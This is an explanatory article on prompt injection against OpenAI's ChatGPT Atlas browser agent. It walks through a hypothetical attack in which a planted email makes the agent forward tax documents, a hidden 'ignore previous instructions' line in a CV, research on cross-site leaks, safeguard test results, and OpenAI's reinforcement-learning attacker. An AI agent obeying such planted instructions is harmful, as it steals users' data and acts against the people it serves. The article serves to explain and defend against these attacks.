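# OpenAI's acknowledgment that prompt injection in ChatGPT Atlas is unsolved

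## ChatGPT Atlas and how a web page can hijack a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser that OpenAI, the company that makes the ChatGPT chatbot, released for macOS on 21 October 2025 and shut down on 9 August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025), it ran on Chromium, the open-source engine that also powers Google's Chrome. Atlas added ChatGPT to the browser window, where the chatbot could see the page the user had open, answer questions about it and, in one mode, operate the browser.

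Agent mode made ChatGPT a browser agent, an AI model that views web pages and clicks, types and navigates on the user's behalf. Free users could download Atlas, but OpenAI offered agent mode only as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a user planning a dinner party who gives the agent a recipe. The agent finds a grocery store, adds the ingredients to a cart and orders them to the user's house.

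Errands like this require access to the user's accounts. Atlas let new users import their saved passwords, and the agent worked in the same browser where users were signed in to their mail, shops and bank. OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching other programs on the computer. The agent paused on certain sensitive sites unless the user was watching, and users could also run it without access to their signed-in accounts. OpenAI still warned in its launch post that instructions hidden in a web page or an email might override the agent's intended behavior and lead to stolen data or unwanted actions, and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack".

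### Whose instructions?

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system serves the attacker instead of the user. In Atlas, the user typed instructions to the agent, but the agent also had to read other material to do its tasks, such as web pages, emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and forum comments. Anyone who could write in that material could put instructions there.

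The instruction can be hidden from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Security specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. It differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its rules, because here the user is the victim.

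OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. The comparison fits the method well enough, because the attacker writes persuasive text and needs no flaw in the browser's code, but it does not explain why the text works on a machine.

### Why a language model has no firm boundary

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's form input straight into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this because the program sets the command and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

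David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent of the database engine's separate places for commands and values. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page, and the model uses all of them to make its prediction.

Developers try to add a boundary by putting special markers around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the user, the model or an outside source such as a web page, and by training the model to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much of this labelling the model retains internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to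 use the model's internal activations to identify which role's markers surrounded each passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the traces the markers left in the activations.

Ye and colleagues then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. The model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85%, and at 83% with every marker removed. When they wrapped the whole conversation in the marker for user text, which falsely labeled the reasoning as the user's, the figure was again 85%, so the wording had outweighed the label. The same kind of measurement also predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attackers succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion of roles was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. The gardening test used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so the exact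 figures may not hold for the model inside Atlas. The results still give the general claim a mechanism, in which a line on a web page that sounds like a user's request gains some of the authority of one.

Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's own message would not be a satisfactory answer either. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups point out that agents often *should* follow instructions they come across during a task. Users leave things out, so the agent has to rely on other sources, such as a form that explains how to fill it in or a manual that lists the steps. The agent must therefore tell which instructions it may follow, and it has no dependable way to do that.

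### One errand, step by step

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which a user asks the agent to review unread emails and summarise the key points. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions for the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.

1. The attacker writes the email and sends it. The attacker needs no password, no malicious software and no access to the user's computer.
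2. The user, signed in to a mail account in Atlas, types the request. The model's input now holds the user's words and OpenAI's own instructions, and nothing from the attacker.
3. The agent opens the inbox and goes through the unread messages. The text of each one joins the model's input, since the model cannot summarise a message it has not read. **The attacker's text enters here.** Nothing bad has happened yet, and no agent could do the job without this step.
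4. The model produces its next action from everything in its input. If the user's request prevails, the agent summarises the message and opens the next one. If the attacker's text prevails, the agent searches the mailbox for tax documents.
5. The agent forwards the documents to the attacker's address and presses send. **The harm occurs here**, when the documents leave the account. Security researchers call this exfiltration: sending a user's private data to someone who should not have it.

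Step 5 looks to the mail provider like a signed-in customer forwarding a message. OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, including sending an email, so the attack succeeds only if the agent skips the question or the user clicks yes without reading. Defenders can try to make the attacker's text powerless at step 4, or accept that it will sometimes work and block the sending at step 5.

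### The same-origin policy and the agent

Browsers already have a strong rule, the same-origin policy, that stops a script on a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An *origin* is the combination of a page's scheme (HTTP or its encrypted form, HTTPS), host name and port number, and two pages share an origin only if all three match. A script on a forum page therefore cannot read the bank balance in the next tab. Without this rule, according to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, one compromised script could expose everything in the browser.

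The policy restricts scripts but not the user, who may copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into the forum, because browsers assume that users who do this intend to. Like the user, a browser agent sees pages as the browser displays them and acts by clicking and typing, so the policy does not restrict it either. The agent also keeps a history of what it has seen, so text from one site is still in the model's input when the agent reaches the next. An instruction planted on the forum page can therefore get the agent to copy another site's contents into the forum, which a script planted there could not do.

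Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested this on five browsers, including Atlas. In each run, the user first had the agent do a harmless task on a page with private information, such as an imitation bank, pharmacy or email site. The user then moved to a second page, modelled on a site such as Reddit or GitHub, where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal that information. They counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of 150 runs. The rate depended heavily on the second page. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page, but in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker can only post text. The sample is small, with three manual runs for each pair of sites, and the pages were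 synthetic, so the result shows that the gap existed in Atlas in mid-2026 but is much weaker evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

In a side experiment with no attacker, Wang and colleagues embedded a page from one origin inside a page from another. They had the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, summarise everything visible and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. The agent copied the embedded page's data into the outer page every time. The browser did not let one origin's scripts read the other's data, but the agent was summarising the screen, where the two appeared as one page. When the agent instead visited the pages one after the other and neither contained a planted instruction, the researchers saw no leaks.

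Agentic browsers vary widely in how much reach they give their agents. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), University of Washington researchers examined seven of them and found that in the least restrictive, a malicious site whose injection succeeds can use the agent to steal content from other origins. Google has described the same danger for Chrome. It notes that an agent has to work across sites, for example to collect ingredients on one and fill a shopping cart on another, but that an attacker who controls an unrestricted agent could effectively bypass Site Isolation, the Chrome mechanism that keeps sites separate.

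In the tax-document attack, the agent reads the malicious message, finds the documents and forwards them without leaving the mail site, so the same-origin policy does not block any of these steps.

### Rules in code and safeguards that rely on judgment

A *deterministic control* is a limit that code enforces regardless of what the model decides. The ban on downloads in Atlas appears to be one. If the browser gives the agent no way to download a file, an attacker gains nothing by persuading the agent to try.

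Other safeguards depend on a model judging correctly. OpenAI can train the agent to ignore orders found in web pages, or add a warning to its standing instructions. It can also run a classifier, a separate model that scores text as hostile or harmless. These measures can catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, but they make mistakes, and the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a classifier catches 99 injections in 100 and an attacker sends 200 differently worded ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts will have a higher chance of success.

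Some safeguards are hard to classify. OpenAI wrote that its agents are "designed to ask" before they send an email, which could mean that code forces them to ask or that training only makes them likely to. The difference matters a good deal at step 5.

Deterministic controls also block legitimate uses. A rule that the agent may email only addresses the user has typed would stop the tax-document attack however cleverly the attacker worded it, but it would also stop the agent from answering a new customer. David C relays a broader rule from an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An agent that had just read a stranger's email would then have no more power over the mailbox than the stranger has. This rule is safe, but it rules out much of what people would want a browser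 agent for.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* nonetheless argues for relying mainly on controls of this kind. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing the limits outside it. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, and the record of broken defences it cites supports the conjecture. It also acknowledges that permissions are harder to set for a browser agent than for a phone app. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. A browser agent gets a new job with every request, and somebody has to turn that request into permissions that code can enforce. How to do so reliably is still a research question.

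The main dates after the launch of Atlas are these:

- **22 October 2025:** OpenAI's security chief calls prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a post that Willison quotes on his weblog.
- **7 November 2025:** OpenAI publishes its general account of prompt injection and of its defences.
- **22 December 2025:** OpenAI describes an automated attacker that it trained to find injections, and writes that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".
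- **9 July 2026:** OpenAI announces the end of Atlas, as reported in Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026).
- **9 August 2026:** Atlas stops working, on the date set in OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and its agent functions move into other ChatGPT products.

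## October and November 2025: OpenAI calls prompt injection unsolved

### What the launch material disclosed

OpenAI's launch post for Atlas discussed prompt injection in two paragraphs. In one, OpenAI warned about hidden instructions and stolen data. In the other, it reported thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its maker's behalf to find its weaknesses, and referred readers to the system card of an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. The post advised users to run the agent in logged-out mode and to monitor what it did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more relaxed about monitoring in the launch livestream, saying of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to," according to Axios. During the demonstration, OpenAI staff did acknowledge that giving ChatGPT control of the browser carried security risks, Fortune (2025) reported that day.

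In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) wrote that his biggest complaint about the launch was the lack of detail on prompt injection. The launch post had "mostly punted that question" to the system card.

A system card is the report in which OpenAI describes how it tested a product for risks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) dates from 17 July, three months before Atlas. ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser instead of the user's own, and it could also run code in a terminal and read connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI listed six measures against injection:

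- training the model to resist it
- automated monitors and filters
- confirmations before certain actions
- Watch Mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops watching
- limits on what the terminal could fetch from the network
- switching off ChatGPT's memory, so that an injection could not extract anything from it

OpenAI added that the list was incomplete. Several cybersecurity organisations had carried out red-teaming alongside its own staff, and OpenAI withheld the details of the attacks so as not to help later attackers.

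The card includes results from four tests OpenAI ran on the trained model. Each figure below is the share of cases in which the model ignored the planted instruction. Operator was OpenAI's earlier browser agent, which it had run on GPT-4o and o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions and theft attempts on web pages, text browser, machine-generated examples | 99.5% | not given | not given |
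| The same in the visual browser, with scenarios from red-teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first go and fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The model scores lower on tests that more closely resemble real theft. The tax-document email belongs in the last row, because the agent has to search the mailbox before it can steal anything, and the model failed a third of those cases. On both theft tests, the new agent also did worse than the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI cautioned that the figures covered the model alone, without the monitors, confirmations or Watch Mode, so they overstate how often an attack on the whole product would have succeeded. They also come from test sets built to be hard. Even so, the launch post for Atlas contained no test results of its own, and the source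 it referred to showed that the model could not be relied on to protect private data without other safeguards.

OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had trained the agent to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and its help page for Atlas says ChatGPT "is trained to ask before taking many important actions". The confirmation therefore depended on the model's judgment. In OpenAI's tests the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked in 99.9% of cases for high-stakes messages and in all cases for financial transactions. These tests measured whether the agent makes mistakes, and OpenAI describes none in which a web page tells the agent to skip the question, as an attacker's page would.

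Soon after the launch, several security researchers manipulated the Atlas agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc, according to Fortune (2025). In *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, Nolan (2025) describes a user's demonstration in which buttons on a web page made the agent overwrite the clipboard with malicious links that the user might later paste. Researchers at NeuralTrust then found that the browser's address bar could treat malicious text resembling a web address as a trusted command. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) records this finding as an AI incident.

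### Stuckey's post of 22 October

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), published a long post on X the day after the launch. Nolan reports that when Fortune asked OpenAI for comment, the company referred the magazine to Stuckey's post.

Stuckey wrote that some attackers might only try to "bias the agent's opinion while shopping", while others would try to make it fetch and leak credentials or private data from the user's email. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity went through the post line by line on his weblog, mbgsec, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. He was pleased to see the shopping example, since discussions of injection tend to cover only stolen data. A skewed recommendation is also harder to defend against. The agent sends nothing to a stranger and makes no purchase the user did not ask for, so neither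 a confirmation nor a block on outgoing data would catch it.

Other companies' browsers had the same weakness. Hours after the Atlas launch, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published several attacks on them. Nolan reports that an attacker could hide commands in an image, and Perplexity's Comet would carry them out when the user took a screenshot. In a browser named Fellou, just visiting a malicious page could trigger an attack. Futurism's *Barred Out* reports that Brave had warned that a user signed in to a bank could lose money by asking for a summary of a Reddit post.

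Stuckey wrote that OpenAI's long-term goal was for people to trust the agent with their browser as they would "your most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". Willison thought this was an extraordinary level of trust. He also objected to the comparison, because he would let a friend use his signed-in browser only if the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system faces none. Bargury thought the goal sounded like a promise that much smarter models would one day solve prompt injection. He thought engineers could already do a lot about it without further model training.

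Stuckey said the safeguards for the launch included extensive red-teaming, new training techniques "to reward the model for ignoring malicious instructions", overlapping guardrails, and new systems to detect and block attacks. Bargury dismissed the training as mostly wasted effort. About eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had announced the Instruction Hierarchy, research meant to teach models which instructions to trust over others, and in his view attackers had not noticed any difference. The July figures partly contradict him, since the visual browser's score on planted instructions had risen from 82% with the first Operator to 95%. But an attacker can discard failed attempts and keep the ones that work, so a 95% score is not much of an obstacle. Bargury said he would love to learn more about the guardrails, which Stuckey had not described.

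In the sentence that most of the coverage quoted, Stuckey wrote that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that adversaries would spend significant time and resources to make the agent fall for it. In the launch post, OpenAI had conceded only that its safeguards would miss some attacks, which is true of any security product. Stuckey was describing the whole field, where nobody yet had a method that removes the problem. Willison was glad to see him say so, three years after people had begun discussing it.

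George Chalhoub, an assistant professor at the UCL Interaction Centre in London, told Fortune that same week that prompt injection would not be solved. He said some residual risk would always remain because of "the nature of systems that interpret natural language and execute actions". OpenAI took a similar position in December.

### Rapid response and defence in depth

The first protection Stuckey described was a set of "rapid response systems" that OpenAI had built to identify attack campaigns and block them as it became aware of them. Willison liked this approach a lot. OpenAI runs the service centrally and can look for new attack patterns across all its users, so a successful technique should work only briefly. The approach would not help people caught by a new injection before OpenAI noticed it.

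Bargury was much harsher, writing, "Blocking yet another prompt is not a defense strategy it's a PR strategy." He objected even to the term "zero-day", a flaw that attackers exploit before the defender knows of it, because it suggests that each new injection is a rare find. He wrote that attackers now generate injections automatically and always have an infinite supply that works.

Rapid response works better against mass attacks than targeted ones. If an attacker sends the tax-document email to ten thousand mailboxes, OpenAI has many chances to notice it, and a filter written after the first few reports protects everyone else. An email written for one accountant may never attract attention. Automatic rewording makes mass mailings harder to filter, because each recipient can get a different text and the filter has to recognise what the texts have in common. OpenAI used the same technique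 in the automated attacker it described in its December post.

The second line was "defense in depth", which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Stuckey promised to keep investing in more robust models, security monitors and infrastructure controls. Willison worried that the phrase would give people a false sense of security, because if an attack is harder but still possible, someone will get through. He had already made the same objection to the guardrails, writing that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1% until they find it.

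Layered defenses help, but only testing can show how much. If a monitor caught nine in ten of the thefts that got past the model in the July test, the failure rate in the last row of the table would fall from 33% to about 3%. That figure assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the model's. OpenAI has since described its monitors as AI-powered, and text that passes for the user's request with one language model may well do so with another, in which case the monitor would help less than that figure suggests. OpenAI had published no test of the two together, so outsiders could not tell whether the layers' mistakes were independent in Atlas.

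### Logged-out mode

Stuckey then described the controls OpenAI had given users. In logged-out mode, the agent could act for the user without the user's credentials. According to the help page, it would not use existing cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, and would not be signed in to any account without the user's specific approval. Even if an attacker's text hijacked the agent in this mode, the agent would not be logged in to the user's bank unless the user had approved it.

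Neither critic faulted the design of logged-out mode. Willison called it very smart and said he often let coding agents drive a separate browser with none of his signed-in sessions. Bargury asked, "But will people use it when logged in mode is right there?" The launch post presented logged-out mode as optional, and much of what the post advertised would not work in that mode. In one example, the agent reads a team's past documents, does new research on competitors and compiles both into a brief. That task requires access to private files and takes the agent to web pages written by strangers.

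For tasks that require an account, Stuckey said OpenAI thought logged-in mode was most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". Adding ingredients to a shopping cart, for example, was generally safer than a request such as "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A narrow request makes the agent less likely to follow new instructions along the way, and a site with few outside contributors has fewer places to plant them. But a trustworthy site can contain untrustworthy content. During launch week, researchers hid instructions in a Google Doc, even though Google is a reputable company. Attackers can also put instructions in a private mailbox by sending an email to its address.

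Willison thought users should not be making this judgment. He wrote that logged-in mode was "where things get scary" because OpenAI was delegating security decisions to its users, an unfair burden for almost any of them. Chalhoub told Nolan that importing every password and the whole browsing history from Chrome is really easy, and that most people who download these browsers do not understand what they are sharing. The help page was more reassuring about passwords than the coverage, stating that the agent could not use saved passwords or autofill data. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because an agent that is already signed in to a mail account does not need the password.

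Srini Devadas, a computer science professor at MIT, told Fortune that an assistant is useful only if it has the user's data and privileges, but that if attackers can trick it, "it is as if you were tricked". Logged-out mode avoids this risk by giving up most of the data and privileges that make the assistant useful.

### Watch Mode

Watch Mode was meant for sites where the user is signed in and a mistake would be serious. Stuckey said Atlas would alert the user that a site was sensitive and require them to keep its tab active while the agent worked. If they moved away from the tab, the agent would pause.

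Willison tried Watch Mode the same day on GitHub and an online banking site. Neither site seemed to trigger it, and the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application. The test was informal and took place a day after the launch, but it still matters because OpenAI's launch post had named financial institutions as its example of a site where the agent would pause. Perhaps Atlas treated the tab as active as long as it was the front tab in its own window, even if the user was in another program. That would explain why the agent continued, but not why no alert appeared, and it would mean that a user could satisfy Watch Mode while reading something else.

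OpenAI's description of Watch Mode had also changed since July. In the OpenAI system card, Watch Mode came on when the agent was in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account. It stayed on for the rest of the task and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The Atlas launch post mentioned only "specific sensitive sites", and Stuckey mentioned only that the user had to keep the tab active. If the newer wording was precise, a user who left the tab active and walked away would have counted as watching.

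Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* concluded that ChatGPT agent used a heuristic classification, not a fixed policy, to decide which sites were sensitive. If Atlas worked the same way, it could fail to recognise a bank's site as sensitive. Bargury raised a worse possibility, that an attack that hijacked the agent might also fool the AI that turns on Watch Mode. He agreed with Willison that whole sites should require a person to be present, enforced as a hard boundary, but he also saw drawbacks. A rule for all of GitHub would cover many harmless clicks, limit what the agent is good for, and tire users until they stopped paying attention.

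Even if Watch Mode always came on, the user would still have to watch. The agent took ten minutes to add three items to an Amazon cart and sixteen to find flights for a trip, according to Futurism's *Agent Grift*. On launch day, Willison compared the experience to watching a first-time computer user learn to use a mouse, and wrote that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". People use an agent so that they can do something else. In the tax-document attack, the user would need to be looking when the agent opened the wrong message and forwarded it, and to understand what they saw in time to press stop.

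After trying Watch Mode, Willison compared it to a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. He thought it was reasonable in theory but wanted to see it working before he counted it as a meaningful mitigation.

### Praise for the candour, anger at the launch

Bargury and Willison both thanked Stuckey for writing the post. Bargury found it "really awesome" that Stuckey had engaged with the community and acknowledged the issue. Willison concluded that OpenAI was keenly aware of the problem and was working hard to find the right mix of protections. Neither changed his mind about the product. Willison had written on launch day that the risks of browser agents felt "insurmountably high" and that he would trust none of them until security researchers had tested them very thoroughly. After reading Stuckey's post, he remained sceptical of all browser agents and expected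 the next few months to show how well the protections worked.

Others thought the admission made things worse. A University of Sydney (2025) article of 30 October called Atlas a downgrade in browser security because the modern web depends on keeping each site's data separate from other sites' data. An angrier response, flyingpenguin's *OpenAI CISO Admits They Have Become the Theranos of AI*, accused the company of disclosing the danger to protect itself legally while still releasing the browser. The blog had no direct evidence of that motive.

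The complaint does not depend on OpenAI's motive. OpenAI knew of the problem before the launch and chose to release agent mode to paying subscribers as a preview, with a warning. Whether that was responsible depends partly on whether users received a warning they could act on. OpenAI said in the launch post that attacks could get through, but the practical advice about which tasks to attempt while signed in came a day later, on X, where many people who had installed the browser would not have seen it.

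### The post of 7 November

OpenAI moved the advice to its own website seventeen days after the launch, in the general account of prompt injection that it published on 7 November. Most of the measures in it were familiar from Stuckey: training, monitoring, red-teaming, logged-out mode and Watch Mode. The additions were these:

- **Link approval.** ChatGPT would ask the user to approve certain links before visiting them.
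- **Sandboxing.** When a model ran programs or code, as in the company's coding tool Codex, OpenAI confined it to an isolated environment so that an injection could not make harmful changes outside.
- **Monitoring of attackers.** The monitors looked for injections aimed at users, and also for people who were using OpenAI's own platform to develop injections.
- **A bug bounty.** OpenAI would pay outside researchers who showed a realistic attack path that could expose user data.
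- **Controls for organisations.** Employers could decide which features their staff might use.

Unlike the other measures, link approval and sandboxing limit what an agent can do after an injection has succeeded. As worded, the bounty rewards only the discovery of data leaks. A researcher might not qualify for demonstrating one of the post's own examples, in which a listing in an apartment search contains an injection meant to make the AI recommend it regardless of what the user asked for.

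OpenAI also gave its only assessment that autumn of how common real attacks were, writing that "we have not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". It gave no figures. The company was better placed than anyone to know, since its monitors covered its own users, but they could miss attacks that resembled normal use. The tax-document attack, for example, would look like a customer forwarding an email. Atlas had also been available for less than three weeks, on one operating system. The statement is decent evidence that no large campaign was under way, but weak evidence about careful attacks on individuals. OpenAI also repeated Stuckey's expectation that adversaries would spend significant time and resources on the problem.

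OpenAI softened its wording slightly in the post. Stuckey's "frontier, unsolved security problem" became "a frontier, challenging research problem", and the word "unsolved" did not appear. OpenAI did describe robustness to deliberate attacks as a long-standing challenge for machine learning and "a hard, open problem", which means much the same thing. It also likened injection to "traditional scams on the web" and expected its own work to be ongoing, which brought it closer to the view it would state outright in December. Banks and mail providers try to keep fraud at a tolerable level and don't expect to eliminate it, so in making the comparison OpenAI was no longer promising to eliminate prompt injection.

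The post repeated Stuckey's other comparison, with the computer viruses of the early 2000s. OpenAI used it to introduce a set of tips, saying that everyone should learn to understand the threat and navigate the risk. When Stuckey made the comparison, Willison doubted that the average user had ever really learned to avoid viruses. He noted that the fight had gone much better on phones, where the platform tightly restricts what software can do. Bargury, who had been comparing injection to malware for almost two years, concluded that giant lists of bad prompts would fail as antivirus software had, even if the list was now hidden in a model's weights. Both men accepted the analogy and thought it supported building restrictions into the system.

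OpenAI advised users to give the agent only the access a task needs, read each confirmation carefully, and prefer specific instructions to broad ones. It also advised them to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's, which the post compared, as Willison had, to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. OpenAI acknowledged that specific instructions make attacks harder but do not prevent all of them. The company promised to publish a report soon on how it detects whether an AI's communication with the internet would transmit information from the user's conversation. Such a check would apply at the last step of the tax-document attack, when the data is about to be sent out.

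## December 2025: the automated attacker OpenAI trained against Atlas

On 22 December 2025, two months after Stuckey's post, OpenAI announced a security update to the Atlas agent. The company had installed a model newly trained to resist injections and had strengthened the safeguards around it. It made the update after finding a new class of attacks with a language model it had trained to look for them.

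### How the attacker builds one attack

Like a person testing the agent by hand, the automated attacker writes an injection, plants it on a page, watches what the agent does and then rewrites the injection. It does this in a simulator instead of the live browser.

1. The attacker model works toward a harmful task for the agent to carry out, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction.
2. While it is still reasoning, the attacker drafts an injection and sends the draft to the simulator.
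3. The simulator runs the browser agent as if the agent had met that injection during its work. OpenAI calls this a *counterfactual rollout*. A rollout is one run of an agent, and this one shows what the agent would do if it met the injection.
4. The simulator returns a full trace of the run, with the agent's private reasoning and its actions.
5. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and runs the simulation again. It repeats this several times.
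6. The attacker commits to a final version. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker model in light of its successes and failures, so that approaches that worked become more common in later attempts.

OpenAI did not describe how the simulator works internally. It gave more detail about GPT-Red, an attacker model it presented in July 2026. The paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes pausing a defending model's run at a chosen point, usually where a tool returns a result, writing the attacker's text into that result, and letting the defender continue. In the tax-document attack, that would mean pausing the agent as it opens the inbox, changing the body of one email and letting it read on.

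Steps 2 to 5 do not change the attacker's weights. Within a single attempt, the attacker improves its draft by reading the trace to see what went wrong. If an injection asking for tax documents fails, for example, the agent may have read the text and dismissed it as a stranger's request, or it may never have scrolled far enough to see it. These failures need different corrections, and the attacker can tell them apart only by reading the trace.

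Wallace and colleagues measured how much this kind of feedback helps an attacker. They gave an attacker model a fixed number of calls to a defending model and had it make its tries either independently or in sequence, where it could learn from earlier ones. More calls raised the success rate in both conditions, but the sequential attacker did better with the same number of calls, especially when that number was large. The task was to make a chat model break its standing instructions, which is simpler than hijacking a browser agent, so the result supports OpenAI's design but doesn't show how well it worked on Atlas.

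### What OpenAI can see and outsiders cannot

OpenAI's automated attacker reads the models' full reasoning in every trace, which OpenAI does not show to users. The company called this an "asymmetric advantage" that raises the odds of finding attacks before outsiders do. It also said it wanted to make full use of its access to the models' internals, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power.

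The advantage is real, but outsiders had more to work with than OpenAI's description suggests. Any paying subscriber could run agent mode against their own page and watch the agent's actions, so they lacked only the full reasoning behind them. Researchers have also trained attackers without access to the target's reasoning. In *PISmith* (2026), the attacking model has only black-box access to its target, so it can send inputs and see the responses, and it learns from a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

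Better information speeds up OpenAI's search, but OpenAI still has to find most of the injections outsiders might use, while an outsider needs only one.

### Why reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and shifts toward the behaviour that scored well. It doesn't need to be given correct answers. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing this method.

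First, making an agent send money takes many steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. The outcome is also all or nothing, since an email is either sent or not. Reinforcement learning can work from a late, all-or-nothing score, whereas methods that improve a text by small, smooth adjustments need a signal that changes gradually.

Training is still difficult when attacks rarely succeed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that *PISmith* takes as its starting point, scores each attempt against the average of its group. If all sixteen attempts in a group fail, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in training a web agent, which learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. An attacker facing a well-defended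 agent would produce many such groups. OpenAI's simulator should reduce the problem, because an attacker that can revise its draft several times is more likely to produce at least one success to learn from.

OpenAI's second reason was that it could train its frontier models directly as attackers. As those models get better at reasoning and planning, the attacker improves too and tests the defences harder. But outside attackers can also use better models, and they do not need OpenAI's permission when a model is open-weight. The benefit to OpenAI therefore depends on its attacker staying ahead of the models outsiders can get.

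The third reason was scale, because OpenAI can add computing power to run more attempts and more rounds of training. It also argued that the process resembles the behavior of human attackers, who also try strategies, observe results and keep what works.

According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red-teaming had produced simple failures, such as getting a model to output a certain string or make one unintended tool call, while its new attacker could steer an agent through harmful workflows lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The company also reported attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It did not describe those strategies, so readers have only one example to judge the claim by.

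*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an OpenAI paper, had already applied reinforcement learning to indirect prompt injection. It identified scoring as a particular difficulty, because attackers can have almost any goal, from stealing data to getting an answer in the wrong language, and no single grader recognises success at all of them.

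### The contest as a min-max problem

Researchers commonly model this kind of contest as a two-player game. OpenAI published no formula in December, but the standard one helps to show what the training can and cannot achieve.

Let D be the agent (the defender) and A the attacker. For a user's task x, the attacker writes an injection a. Let s(D, x, a) equal 1 if the agent then does what the attacker wanted, and 0 otherwise. The average of s over many tasks and injections is the attack success rate, P(D, A). The two objectives together are:

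min_D max_A P(D, A)

The attacker tries to make P as large as possible, and OpenAI tries to build an agent that keeps P small even against the best attacker. Suppose one agent falls for 2% of one attacker's injections and 60% of another's, while a second agent falls for 10% of each. The first agent looks better against the first attacker alone, but the second is better under the min-max objective because its worst case is 10% rather than 60%. A company that trains against a single attacker may end up with the first agent without knowing it.

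The formula also has a trivial solution, which is an agent that does nothing. Developers therefore add a term for usefulness. If U(D, A) is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes while under attack, and λ is a number that sets how heavily a successful attack counts, the defender's objective becomes:

max_D min_A [U(D, A) − λ P(D, A)]

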